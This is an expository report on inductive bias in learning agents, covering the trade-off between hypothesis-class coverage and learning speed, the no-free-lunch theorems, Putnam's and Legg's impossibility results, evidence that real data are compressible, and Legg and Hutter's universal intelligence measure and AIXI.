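# How many assumptions to build into an intelligent agent: the trade-off between coverage and performance

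## What it means to build an assumption into an agent

A learning agent is a system, such as a robot, a program or an animal, that improves its behaviour through experience. Any record of the past fits many rules that disagree about the future, so an agent needs something besides the record to make predictions. Machine learning researchers call this *inductive bias*, meaning everything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one prediction to another. Animals inherit much of their inductive bias. An engineered agent gets it from a designer, who chooses what the agent can represent and which explanations it favours, and must decide how much of this to fix in advance.

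Each assumption a designer builds into an agent narrows its *coverage*, the range of environments in which it does well. Where the assumption holds, the agent performs better, because it has fewer possibilities to rule out before it can predict. The designer therefore trades breadth for speed. This is risky because the assumption may be false where the agent is used, and the designer often has to decide before knowing where that will be.

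### The terms, with a thermostat as the example

One example of an agent is a home thermostat that learns on which days a household is out, so that it can turn the heating down. Its *environment* is whatever produces its observations and rewards: the weather, the walls, and the people, including their habits and how they react to coming home to a cold house. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) formalize this in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. A policy is a function from the history so far to the next action. A deterministic environment is a function from the history and the latest action to the next observation and reward; for a stochastic environment, the function gives their probabilities instead. Because the action is one of the inputs, an agent can change what it will see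 later, unlike a program that only forecasts the weather.

The thermostat's *hypothesis class* is the set of routines that its maker programmed it to consider. If these are all the weekly routines in which each day is either a day in or a day out, there are 2⁷, or 128, hypotheses. Its *prior* is the weight it gives to each hypothesis before its first day in the house, perhaps a lot to "out Monday to Friday" and very little to "out on Tuesdays and Sundays". The choice of prior matters because, as Sunehag and Hutter point out, an agent can be optimal by definition when judged by its own prior and still do much worse in the environment it actually faces.

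Restricting the thermostat to weekly routines is a *hard bias*, because it excludes every other routine. Favouring the office week is a *soft bias*, because unusual routines keep some weight and enough evidence can make one of them outweigh the office week. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described a risk of hard bias in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*. If a learner's fixed language for stating concepts is unsuitable, the learner may be unable to state the right concept, and so unable to learn it, whatever data it sees.

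This report uses two measures of performance, mistake bounds and regret. A *mistake bound* is a proven limit on how many wrong predictions a learner makes. For the thermostat, it is seven misjudged days, as argued below, provided the household keeps a weekly routine. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines *regret* as the extra loss that one predictor incurs relative to another on the same sequence. The thermostat's regret might be the wasted fuel and cold evenings beyond those under the best fixed schedule, which someone who knew the family could have set on the first day. In a household so erratic that no schedule works, the thermostat will make many mistakes but may have hardly any regret.

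If the thermostat is in the home of a nurse who works four days on and four days off, no weekly routine matches the nurse's eight-day cycle. The true environment then lies outside the hypothesis class, which is called *misspecification* (learning theorists also say "nonrealizable"). Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues that realistic agents should expect this. An agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so they generally have to take little compute to simulate, but the world may take much more. Even an idealised agent that considered every computable environment would leave out worlds containing another agent of its own kind, because such an agent is not computable.

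### Mitchell's account of bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave an early account of bias in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). The paper defines bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995). This definition does not explain how to find out which bias a given learner has.

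Mitchell's later textbook answers that, in the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997). A learner's prediction does not in general follow logically from its training examples. So ask which further statements, added to the examples, would make it follow. Write *D* for the examples, *x* for a new case and *L*(*x*, *D*) for what the learner predicts about it. The inductive bias is any minimal set of assertions *B* such that, for every possible target concept, its examples and every new case,

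(*B* ∧ *D* ∧ *x*) ⊢ *L*(*x*, *D*),

where ⊢ means that the right-hand side is provable from the left. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, illustrates the definition with swans. A program sees one white swan and predicts that the next will be white. The missing premise is "all swans are the same colour". With it the prediction is a deduction, and without it a leap. The merit of the definition is that it turns a habit buried in code into a sentence, and a sentence can be true or false of the place where the program runs.

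The textbook's example is a learner that predicts on which days a person will enjoy a sport. Six attributes, such as sky, wind and humidity, describe each day, and their values can combine in 96 ways. A concept is any subset of those 96 possible days, so there are 2⁹⁶ possible concepts, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The learner considers only the 973 concepts that are conjunctions, such as "sunny and warm, whatever the other attributes". It keeps every conjunction that fits the examples so far and predicts only when all the remaining conjunctions agree. Its bias is the assumption that the true concept is among the 973. If that assumption is true, its predictions follow logically from the examples.

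The assertion is false if the person enjoys sunny and cloudy days but not rainy ones. Suppose the learner sees one day of each kind, alike in every other respect. Any conjunction that covers both the sunny and the cloudy day must ignore the sky, so it also covers the rainy day. No hypothesis in the class therefore fits all three examples, even though the examples are accurate.

An obvious repair is to admit all 2⁹⁶ concepts. Then the truth is certainly in the class, and the learner is useless. Every concept that fits the examples and counts some unseen day as enjoyable has a twin that differs from it on that day alone, and the twin fits the examples equally well. The surviving concepts therefore split exactly in half over every day the learner has not yet seen. (The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this observation.)

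The chapter also ranks learners by how much they assume. A learner that memorises its examples and classifies nothing else has no inductive bias and never generalises. The cautious learner with its 973 conjunctions assumes more and can classify some unseen days. A bolder learner assumes still more. It adopts the most specific conjunction that fits and treats every day outside it as a bad one, so it can classify every day. A stronger bias lets a learner classify more unseen cases, but whether it classifies them correctly depends on whether the bias is correct.

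Soft bias fits this scheme less neatly, since a weight is not simply true or false, but its effect can be just as large. Yudkowsky imagines an urn of ten balls from which the first three draws, without replacement, are all red. Someone who knows that the urn began with five red and five white balls should put the chance of a fourth red at 2/7. Someone who believes that a proportion was picked at random between 0 and 1, and the balls coloured accordingly, should say 4/5. If each ball had an independent one-in-four chance of being red, the answer is still 1/4, as it was before the first draw. The first two people would both have given even odds on the first draw, but seeing three red balls lowers the first person's estimate of drawing another red and raises the second's.

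### Three learners and one sequence

In a smaller example, we can calculate exactly how much performance a learner loses by covering more possibilities. The learner predicts each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with a list of *N* hypotheses, each of which specifies the whole sequence. Before each prediction, it discards the hypotheses that the data have refuted, then predicts the symbol that most of the remaining ones predict, choosing 0 if there is a tie. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, calls this the halving algorithm and finds the idea in work from as early as 1972.

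Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, use repeated halving to bound the number of mistakes a learner makes when it starts with a list of *N* hypotheses. Each time the learner errs, at least half of the hypotheses still on its list predicted the wrong symbol, and it removes them. After *M* mistakes, at most *N*/2ᴹ hypotheses remain. The true hypothesis is always among them, so *N*/2ᴹ is at least 1, and therefore *M* is at most log₂ *N*. The argument uses no probabilities and holds whichever hypothesis on the list is true, but it doesn't establish when the mistakes will occur.

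Give three such learners three different assumptions:

- "The sequence is constant." This leaves 2 hypotheses, all 0s or all 1s, and allows 1 mistake.
- "The sequence repeats every 8 steps." The first eight symbols are free and fix all the rest, which makes 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses and allows 8 mistakes. The nurse's household belongs here.
- "It is some sequence of length *n*." This leaves 2ⁿ hypotheses and allows *n* mistakes.

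A bound of *n* mistakes in *n* predictions guarantees nothing. The third learner's list splits evenly at every step, as it did for the sport learner with its 2⁹⁶ concepts, so past observations never favor one prediction over the other. Sutherland and Hu treat the setting as a game against Nature, and with no restriction on its moves, Nature can declare every prediction wrong. The second learner is in the same position for its first eight steps, when its votes also tie. Its assumption doesn't help until step nine, but from then on it makes no mistakes.

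The second learner can handle every sequence the first can, and others too, but it may make up to seven more mistakes in total. Those mistakes matter a lot over ten steps and very little over a million. Noisy data show a similar pattern. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, drew 100 samples of ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted each sample with a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial. The lines missed the true curve in much the same way every time. The eighth-degree polynomials came close to it on average but varied enormously between samples because they were fitting the noise. The quadratics were close on average and stable across samples. With 100 points in each sample, the eighth-degree polynomials were about as stable as the quadratics, so a correct assumption helps most when data are scarce.

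The size of a class roughly indicates how many mistakes the learner might make, but not whether the class contains the true sequence. Littlestone notes that the logarithm of the size can overstate the number of mistakes. In an adaptation of his example, the assumption "all 0s except for a single 1 somewhere in the first 256 steps" has 256 hypotheses, as many as the eight-step class. Yet a learner that predicts 0 until the 1 appears makes at most one mistake, because the position of the 1 identifies the sequence. The assumptions "the sequence is constant" and "the symbols strictly alternate" each have 2 hypotheses and allow 1 mistake, but they have no sequence in common, so their size can't show which of them, if either, is true. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that learning theory gives a reason to choose a small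 class but no way to decide which one.

Suppose the first learner, which assumes a constant sequence, is given 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Its two hypotheses tie at the first step, and it correctly predicts 0. It then eliminates "all 1s" and predicts 0 again, but the next symbol is 1. The learner has now made the one mistake its bound allows, and it has no hypotheses left. The proof of the bound requires the true hypothesis to stay on the list. Here it was never on the list, so the bound does not limit how many more mistakes the learner can make.

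What happens next depends on details that the designer may never have considered. If the program keeps predicting 0, it is wrong at every second step for as long as it runs, and its regret against a predictor that alternates grows without limit. Starting afresh after each refutation, and assuming that the sequence is constant from the latest symbol on, looks more sensible but does worse. The program then always predicts a repeat of the last symbol, so it makes 99 mistakes in the first 100 steps of the alternating sequence, where a coin would make about 50. The eight-step learner makes four mistakes on this sequence and then no more. Yudkowsky describes the general case, in which a bias that concentrates on sequences that do not occur takes weight away from those that do, and the learner may then learn slowly, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

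A single corrupted symbol in an otherwise constant sequence is also enough to empty the first learner's list of hypotheses, and the blog post *Binomial Weighting* cautions that one cannot generally hope for a hypothesis that never errs. An empty list at least shows the designer that something is wrong. If every hypothesis gives every outcome some probability, the designer gets no such warning, because no finite run of data strictly refutes any of them.

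A designer who does not want to exclude any hypothesis can rely on soft bias alone, but then needs a rule for weighting the hypotheses. One well-known rule weights them by the length of their descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A line or two of code can produce a million alternating symbols, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. The length also depends on what information is already available. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy.

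*Solomonoff induction* predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. Sterkenburg adds that expecting the world to follow computable patterns is still an inductive assumption, though a very broad one.

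## Proofs that every learner needs some assumption

The learner that admitted all 2⁹⁶ concepts about enjoyable days could not classify any unseen day, and the *no-free-lunch theorems* extend that result to other problems. Some of these theorems compare learners by their average performance over all possible problems. Others show that every learner fails on some problem that a different learner can solve. Nearly all researchers accept the mathematics, but they disagree about how much it matters to someone designing a learner.

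### A proof by counting

Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting. An unknown function assigns one of *k* outputs to each of *n* inputs, and a learner sees the correct outputs for *m* of the inputs. Each of the other *n* − *m* inputs could still have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. Fixing the output of one unseen input leaves *n* − *m* − 1 inputs free, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions have that output there. This count is the same for every output, so the functions that fit the data divide equally among all *k* predictions for that input.

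In their example there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner observes that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11, and has to predict *f*(0). Sixteen inputs are unseen, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. Of these, 19¹⁵ (about 15 quintillion) have *f*(0) = 0, and the same number have each other value of *f*(0). A statistician who starts with equal weight on every function and applies Bayes' rule will still give each value a probability of 1/19. Testing on held-out data doesn't help either. If the statistician draws functions at random until one passes the test, that function is still random on every input outside the test.

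Most people would guess that *f*(x) = x, and so that *f*(0) = 0. A rival function is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits the data perfectly, but at 0 it gives 9. The rival belongs to both a large class of functions and a small one. It is one of the 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, which can fit three points in many ways, and a student of learning theory might reject it for that reason. It is also one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, a class the same size as the straight lines a₁x + a₀, which include *f*(x) = x.

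In both classes, two observations are enough to fix the two coefficients, and someone who had seen only *f*(4) and *f*(8) would have predicted *f*(11) correctly with either the lines or the cubics. The classes differ only in their predictions for later observations. If the truth is *f*(x) = x, the lines do well on these and the cubics do badly, and if the truth is the rival, the reverse holds. The classes are equally small, so size gives no reason to prefer either.

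Ebtekar and colleagues took the cubics' terms x³ − 4x² from a function they had made to fit the observations, which is a fair objection to the cubics because the standard guarantees require the designer to fix the class before seeing the data. But the objection gives no reason to prefer the lines. Grouping the 130,321 polynomials by their coefficients of x³ and x² gives 361 classes of 361 functions, and the lines are one of these classes. Exactly 19 of the classes contain a function that fits all three observations, and these 19 functions, x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) for c from 0 to 18, give 19 different answers for *f*(0). A designer who had chosen any of those 19 classes in advance would have found a function in it that fit the data. The reason to favour the lines is a preference for low-degree polynomials, which comes from the designer and not from the data. That preference doesn't suit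 every simple function. The function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is very easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it terribly.

### Learning the bias from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting to show that the past success of straight lines is no reason to expect another one. Suppose that a learner faces a series of problems like the one above, and is even shown the whole function after each problem. If we number all 19¹⁹ possible functions, the rule that links each problem to the number of its function is itself an unknown function, and the learner has seen its first few values. The original proof applies, with 19¹⁹ possible outputs in place of 19. Even if *f*(x) = x was the answer to the first thousand problems, the possible continuations divide equally among all 19¹⁹ answers to the next one.

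Evolution also needs a starting assumption, however much time it has. The paper describes an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function. Each day brings one number as input, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. After inputs of 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the first generation contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of them will survive a new input on the fourth day, the same as chance. Selection changes the population exactly as Bayes' rule changes a prior, so it needs an uneven starting population to do better than chance on new inputs. The paper suggests that life had one, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes simple functions more common than others. On that account, the biases that animals inherit come partly from chemistry, not only from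 ancestral experience.

### What Wolpert's theorems average over

The best-known theorems are David Wolpert's, from the 1990s; Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) restates Wolpert's theorems. They cover only errors on inputs that were absent from the training data, so memorising that data doesn't improve a learner's score. For a broad range of ways to score errors, every learning algorithm has the same total error when summed over all possible target functions with equal weight.

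*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this kind of result with breakfast. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories. A learning algorithm is a rule that gives a prediction for each of the seven possible records of earlier mornings, including the empty record on the first morning, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in three others, and three in the last. An algorithm that predicts good oatmeal after good oatmeal therefore has the same distribution of mistakes across the eight histories as one that predicts bad oatmeal after good.

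The equality also covers methods for choosing between algorithms. In *cross-validation*, a standard method, one trains several algorithms on part of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most. Wolpert works through a case with two candidates, one that predicts the more common label in the data and one that predicts the less common label. If the true function is constant, anti-cross-validation is wrong every time. But there must then be another way of weighting the possible functions under which it does better than random guessing and cross-validation does worse. The theorems equate only the averages, so one algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a little on many others.

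Critics have objected since the 1990s that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible functions. Wolpert answers that this gives no reason to use any particular algorithm until the critic specifies *how* the distribution is uneven. He also has a theorem that averages over all priors instead of all functions, and it shows that an algorithm that wins under some priors must lose correspondingly under the others. This theorem adds less than it appears to, because an algorithm's expected error is the sum of its errors on the individual functions, weighted by the prior. Averaging evenly over priors averages those weights, which gives the uniform prior again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also find the theorem inconclusive, since anyone who doubted the even weighting of functions can doubt the even weighting of priors. But Wolpert is still right to ask for specifics, because "the world is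 not random" rules out neither the lines nor the cubics.

### Results that need no average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker statement that does not depend on the weights. Every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. They cite a classification theorem from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. For any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, while another learner makes no errors on that task.

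The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found a result of this kind by 1963, while attacking Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short modern proof. For any computable predictor that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, 0 or 1, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at every step and writing down a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A program can produce this sequence because a program can run the predictor, yet the predictor never converges on the right answers. If the loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability given to the symbol that appeared, the predictor loses at least one bit per step, while a second predictor that contains the program for this sequence loses nothing. The first predictor's regret relative to the second therefore grows without limit.

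The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. For example, the rule "predict whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie" gets every symbol wrong in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule first predicts 0, so the construction makes the first symbol 1. The rule then predicts 1, so the second symbol is 0. This produces a tie, and the cycle repeats.

A designer could patch the rule so that it follows the troublesome sequence for as long as the data match it, and returns to the old rule if they stop matching. The patched rule learns everything the old one could, plus that sequence, but there is another sequence it cannot learn. Putnam concluded that there is no cleverest learning machine. A mixture of *all* computable predictors does learn every computable pattern, but Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute such a mixture. Mercier, Lopez-Wild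 and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found that when the hypotheses are richer and can include statements of arithmetic, several natural ways of assigning probabilities to them are not computable either.

Putnam's argument leaves open the possibility that the failures are all exotic. Perhaps a short, elegant program could learn every sequence simple enough to matter. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved that it could not. Legg allows a predictor unlimited computing time and unlimited data, and counts it as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The proof takes three steps:

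1. To write the sequence that defeats a predictor, a program needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that reverse its output. The Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence is therefore at most that of the predictor plus a constant.
2. Suppose that the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*.
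3. The predictor's own complexity is therefore at least *n*, give or take the constant.

So a predictor that is certain to learn whatever a million-bit program can generate must itself be about a million bits long. Legg also shows that this length is nearly enough. For programs of up to *n* bits, he describes a predictor of about *n* bits plus a term that grows like log *n*. It runs all these programs side by side and follows one whose output matches the data. Many of the programs get stuck and never produce another symbol, so the predictor needs a way to determine when to stop waiting for them. Legg therefore builds in the exact number of programs that keep going. No general method can calculate this number, because a predictor that used one would need to store little more than *n* itself and would be far shorter than the theorem permits.

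The theorem allows some broad learners to be very simple. The rule "always predict 0" is tiny, yet it learns any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however long and disordered the beginning. But a designer who wants a program that can run and is guaranteed to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must build more information into it, because the program can't get that information by observing the sequence. A learner can therefore have few assumptions, in the sense that it excludes very few possibilities, and still need a great deal of built-in knowledge to handle those that remain.

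Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, examines how common the failures are, counting a predictor as successful on a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. When a predictor succeeds, the predictor and the symbols up to that point determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of symbols, so each predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences. It fails on uncountably many, because the set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s is uncountable. Every predictor also has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite, and the two never succeed on the same sequence.

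A looser standard allows a predictor to keep making mistakes, provided that they become vanishingly rare. The predictor then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these still form what topologists call a *meagre* set. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a finite string. A set is meagre if the second player can always steer the sequence out of it. Here, the second player does so by adding a string that contradicts each of the predictor's guesses and is as long as everything written so far. After each such turn the predictor has been wrong at least half the time, so its mistakes never become rare. Belot has similar results for predictors that give probabilities and for the case in which both the predictor and the sequence must be computable.

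Belot's results don't show that failure is likely, because a meagre set can have probability one. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, for instance, the share of heads approaches one half with probability one, yet the sequences with that property form a meagre set. The results don't depend on any weighting of the possible worlds, so a designer can't use them to estimate how often a learner will fail.

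### Whether real data escape the theorems

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) hold that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct bearing on how people should build learners. If a classifier predicts labels better than chance, storing the classifier and corrections to its predictions takes less space than storing the labels themselves. But almost all random data are incompressible. The probability that a random string has a description *k* bits shorter than itself is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, that on a large enough set of random labels, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems consists almost entirely of such incompressible cases, so their practical relevance depends on whether the data people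 care about are also incompressible.

The datasets they tested are compressible. An ordinary compression program reduced a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and the LibriSpeech collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the software needed to unpack them. When they shuffled the data first, the same program reduced the two datasets only to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. They put the probability that uniformly random text would compress as well as the reviews at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

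They then looked for a matching preference in neural networks. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images. Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Neighbouring columns have no special connection, so these assumptions were useless, but the network still predicted well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

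Another experiment tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences that come from short arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences as their shortest formula grew longer. But GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text, so it might have learned this preference for simple sequences. To check this, the researchers had its predecessor GPT-2 generate sequences of 100 binary symbols, both before and after training, and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence by repetition. The average length was 98.36 for coin tosses, about 98.0 for the three sizes of untrained GPT-2, and 60.8, 48.4 and 46.3 for the trained ones.

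With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between 98.36 and 98.0 is far too large to be due to chance, but it is still small. The average would fall by the same amount if one sequence in 270 were a single symbol repeated and all the others were coin tosses. That would be an enormous preference compared with a uniform distribution, under which such a sequence practically never occurs, but a weak one for a learner to rely on. Nearly all of the strong preference appeared during training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks acquire a preference for simplicity from human text, but much weaker evidence that they start with one.

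The paper also disputes the common inference that a person must choose a suitable learner for each problem. Suppose someone uses cross-validation with 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models. The paper calculates that, with a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out data. Having this many candidates does little harm because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. A related test in the paper combined a small network, GoogLeNet, with a large transformer, ViT. A penalty on the transformer's share made the combination rely on GoogLeNet wherever that network fitted the training data. The table gives the percentage of test images each classified correctly on two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a large one, ImageNet.

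| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both, preferring GoogLeNet | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and fell three points short on CIFAR-100. With a different transformer, Swin, there was no such loss. (The penalty is a soft bias.)

These experiments show that the uniform distribution does not describe the data that people train machines on. They also partly meet Wolpert's demand, because "real data have short descriptions" is a specific claim about how the distribution is uneven. How specific the claim is depends on the language of the descriptions. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, one can present *any* prior as a preference for simplicity by inventing a code in which the favoured data are short. Goldblum and colleagues avoid this by committing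 to particular languages, such as Python and arithmetic formulas, so their claim could have turned out false.

The experiments don't make the assumption unnecessary. People collected reviews and speech recordings because they expected to find patterns in them. Inferring that the next dataset will also be compressible means generalising from past problems, and the counting argument shows that this requires a bias. The paper acknowledges that nobody can prove facts about the distribution of real datasets mathematically. The figure of 3.4 points also rests on an assumption, that the new data come from the same source as the held-out data. It concerns only the gap between two error rates, so if all 100 million models are bad, cross-validation will reliably find the best of them, but that model will still be bad. The paper therefore makes a good case that one broad assumption works for many problems,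 but it doesn't show that a learner can do without any.

### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the uniform average behind the theorem that all algorithms are equal on average. Anyone who believes that all functions are equally likely also believes that every unseen label is a coin toss, however many examples they have seen. On this view, the theorem describes a world in which there is nothing to learn. George Boole made the same point in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag. If each ball is equally likely to be black or white, a person can learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has noted that the uniform distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s gives a probability of one to the set of sequences that no program can generate.

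Wolpert replies that he never offered the uniform distribution as a belief about the world, only as a tool for comparing algorithms. That defence is reasonable, but if nobody believes in the distribution, the equality is a fact about a sum and gives no reason to *expect* two algorithms to do equally well on anything. The equality does show that a preference between them must come from something other than the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this for any algorithm that works from data alone.

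Their main argument is that many standard methods don't work from data alone. They take a second input, a model, which is where the user states an assumption. One such method, *empirical risk minimisation*, picks whichever classifier in a given class makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the class contains |*F*| classifiers and there are *n* examples, drawn independently from one source, the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best one in the class by at most

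√(ln |*F*| / 2*n*).

For a class of 361 classifiers and 1,000 examples, that is 5.4 percentage points, whatever the source of the data. A method that picks the classifier with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst in the class. So relative to a given model, one method is clearly better than the other, and by the same reasoning, cross-validation is better than its opposite.

This seems to contradict Wolpert's result that the two methods tie on average. Wolpert measures error only on unseen inputs, while the bound covers all inputs, but this difference rarely matters. With 40 yes-or-no features, evenly spread inputs and fewer than a million examples, the two measures differ by less than about one in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead explain the tie by noting that, under the uniform average, the best and worst classifiers in the class both have an error close to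 one half, so it makes no difference which one a method finds. When the class does contain a useful classifier, the sensible method finds it.

The argument succeeds in defending the methods, but it leaves out the designer's hardest decision, which is choosing the class. The bound depends only on the size of the class, so it is the same for the 361 lines as for the 361 cubics. It guarantees a result close to the best in the class but doesn't limit how poor that best may be. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this. A user can justify a model by pointing to earlier findings, but those findings also rested on assumptions, and trying to justify those soon leads to the general problem of induction that David Hume posed in the eighteenth century.

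They also concede that deep learning fits their picture badly. A large neural network can represent practically any continuous function, so choosing one as the model excludes almost nothing. They attribute the useful bias to an interaction between the network and the training procedure, which tends to settle on simple solutions among the billions that fit the data. Goldblum and colleagues attribute it mostly to the architecture, since networks can generalise well without the usual training procedure. Either way, the designer has built in an assumption without writing it down, which makes it hard to check whether the assumption holds where the system will run.

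## How formal definitions of intelligence choose their environments

A formal definition of intelligence has to state assumptions that the designer of a neural network can leave implicit. If intelligence means doing well in many environments, the definition has to specify which environments count and how much weight each one gets. A designer makes the same two choices when giving a learner a hypothesis class and a prior. The best-known definition includes almost every environment that a computer could simulate, and most objections to it concern the weights it assigns them.

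### Legg and Hutter's measure

After surveying how psychologists and other experts define intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on an informal definition: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over a set of environments μ. The value *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. Goals need no term of their own, because each environment includes the rule that hands out rewards. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits. Every additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts for about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

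An environment must meet two conditions to enter the sum. First, a program must be able to compute the probabilities of its observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter exclude the rest because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them, and because most would be infinitely complex, with little structure to learn. An environment can still include chance events such as fair coin flips, because a very short program can state that each side has a probability of one half, even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter add that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics, and that even if the universe turned out to be uncomputable, a computable approximation would be accurate in a huge range of situations.

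The second condition is that the total reward in an environment never exceeds 1. The usual way to keep totals finite is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but that factor then determines how far ahead the agent plans. With a factor of 0.95, the agent plans about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Capping the total avoids having to choose one horizon for all environments.

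The cap still makes early rewards matter more than late ones. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 2⁻ᵏ in cycle *k* if its action differs from its previous one. If an agent takes ten cycles to discover that it should alternate, less than a thousandth of the total reward is left. An agent that learns slowly will therefore score badly in environments like this, even though the formula has no term for speed of learning.

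The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, and they argue that ordinary intelligence tests do the same. For example, when a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a longer formula fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

Legg and Hutter accept that this preference will sometimes lead an intelligent agent to disaster. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note. Any sensible player has learned to say "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the questioner has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, because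 they take intelligence to mean choosing what is most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

Their measure ranks Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which observations and actions. The learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It gains a little reward in almost every environment, while Deep Blue earns a lot in chess, which has a small weight, and fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter are unsure where a person would rank, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

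To the objection that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible, they reply that those theorems weight all problems equally, while the measure gives some problems more weight than others. The reply is correct, but it makes the ranking of agents depend on the weights, so the ranking is only as well justified as the weights are.

### AIXI and the cost of learning

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter defined in 2000. It starts by giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)). After every observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which increases the relative weight of environments that gave a high probability to what happened. To choose an action, it considers every possible future, weighs each by its probability under the current weighted mixture of environments, and picks the action with the highest expected total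 reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general, and the planning would be infeasible even if one could.

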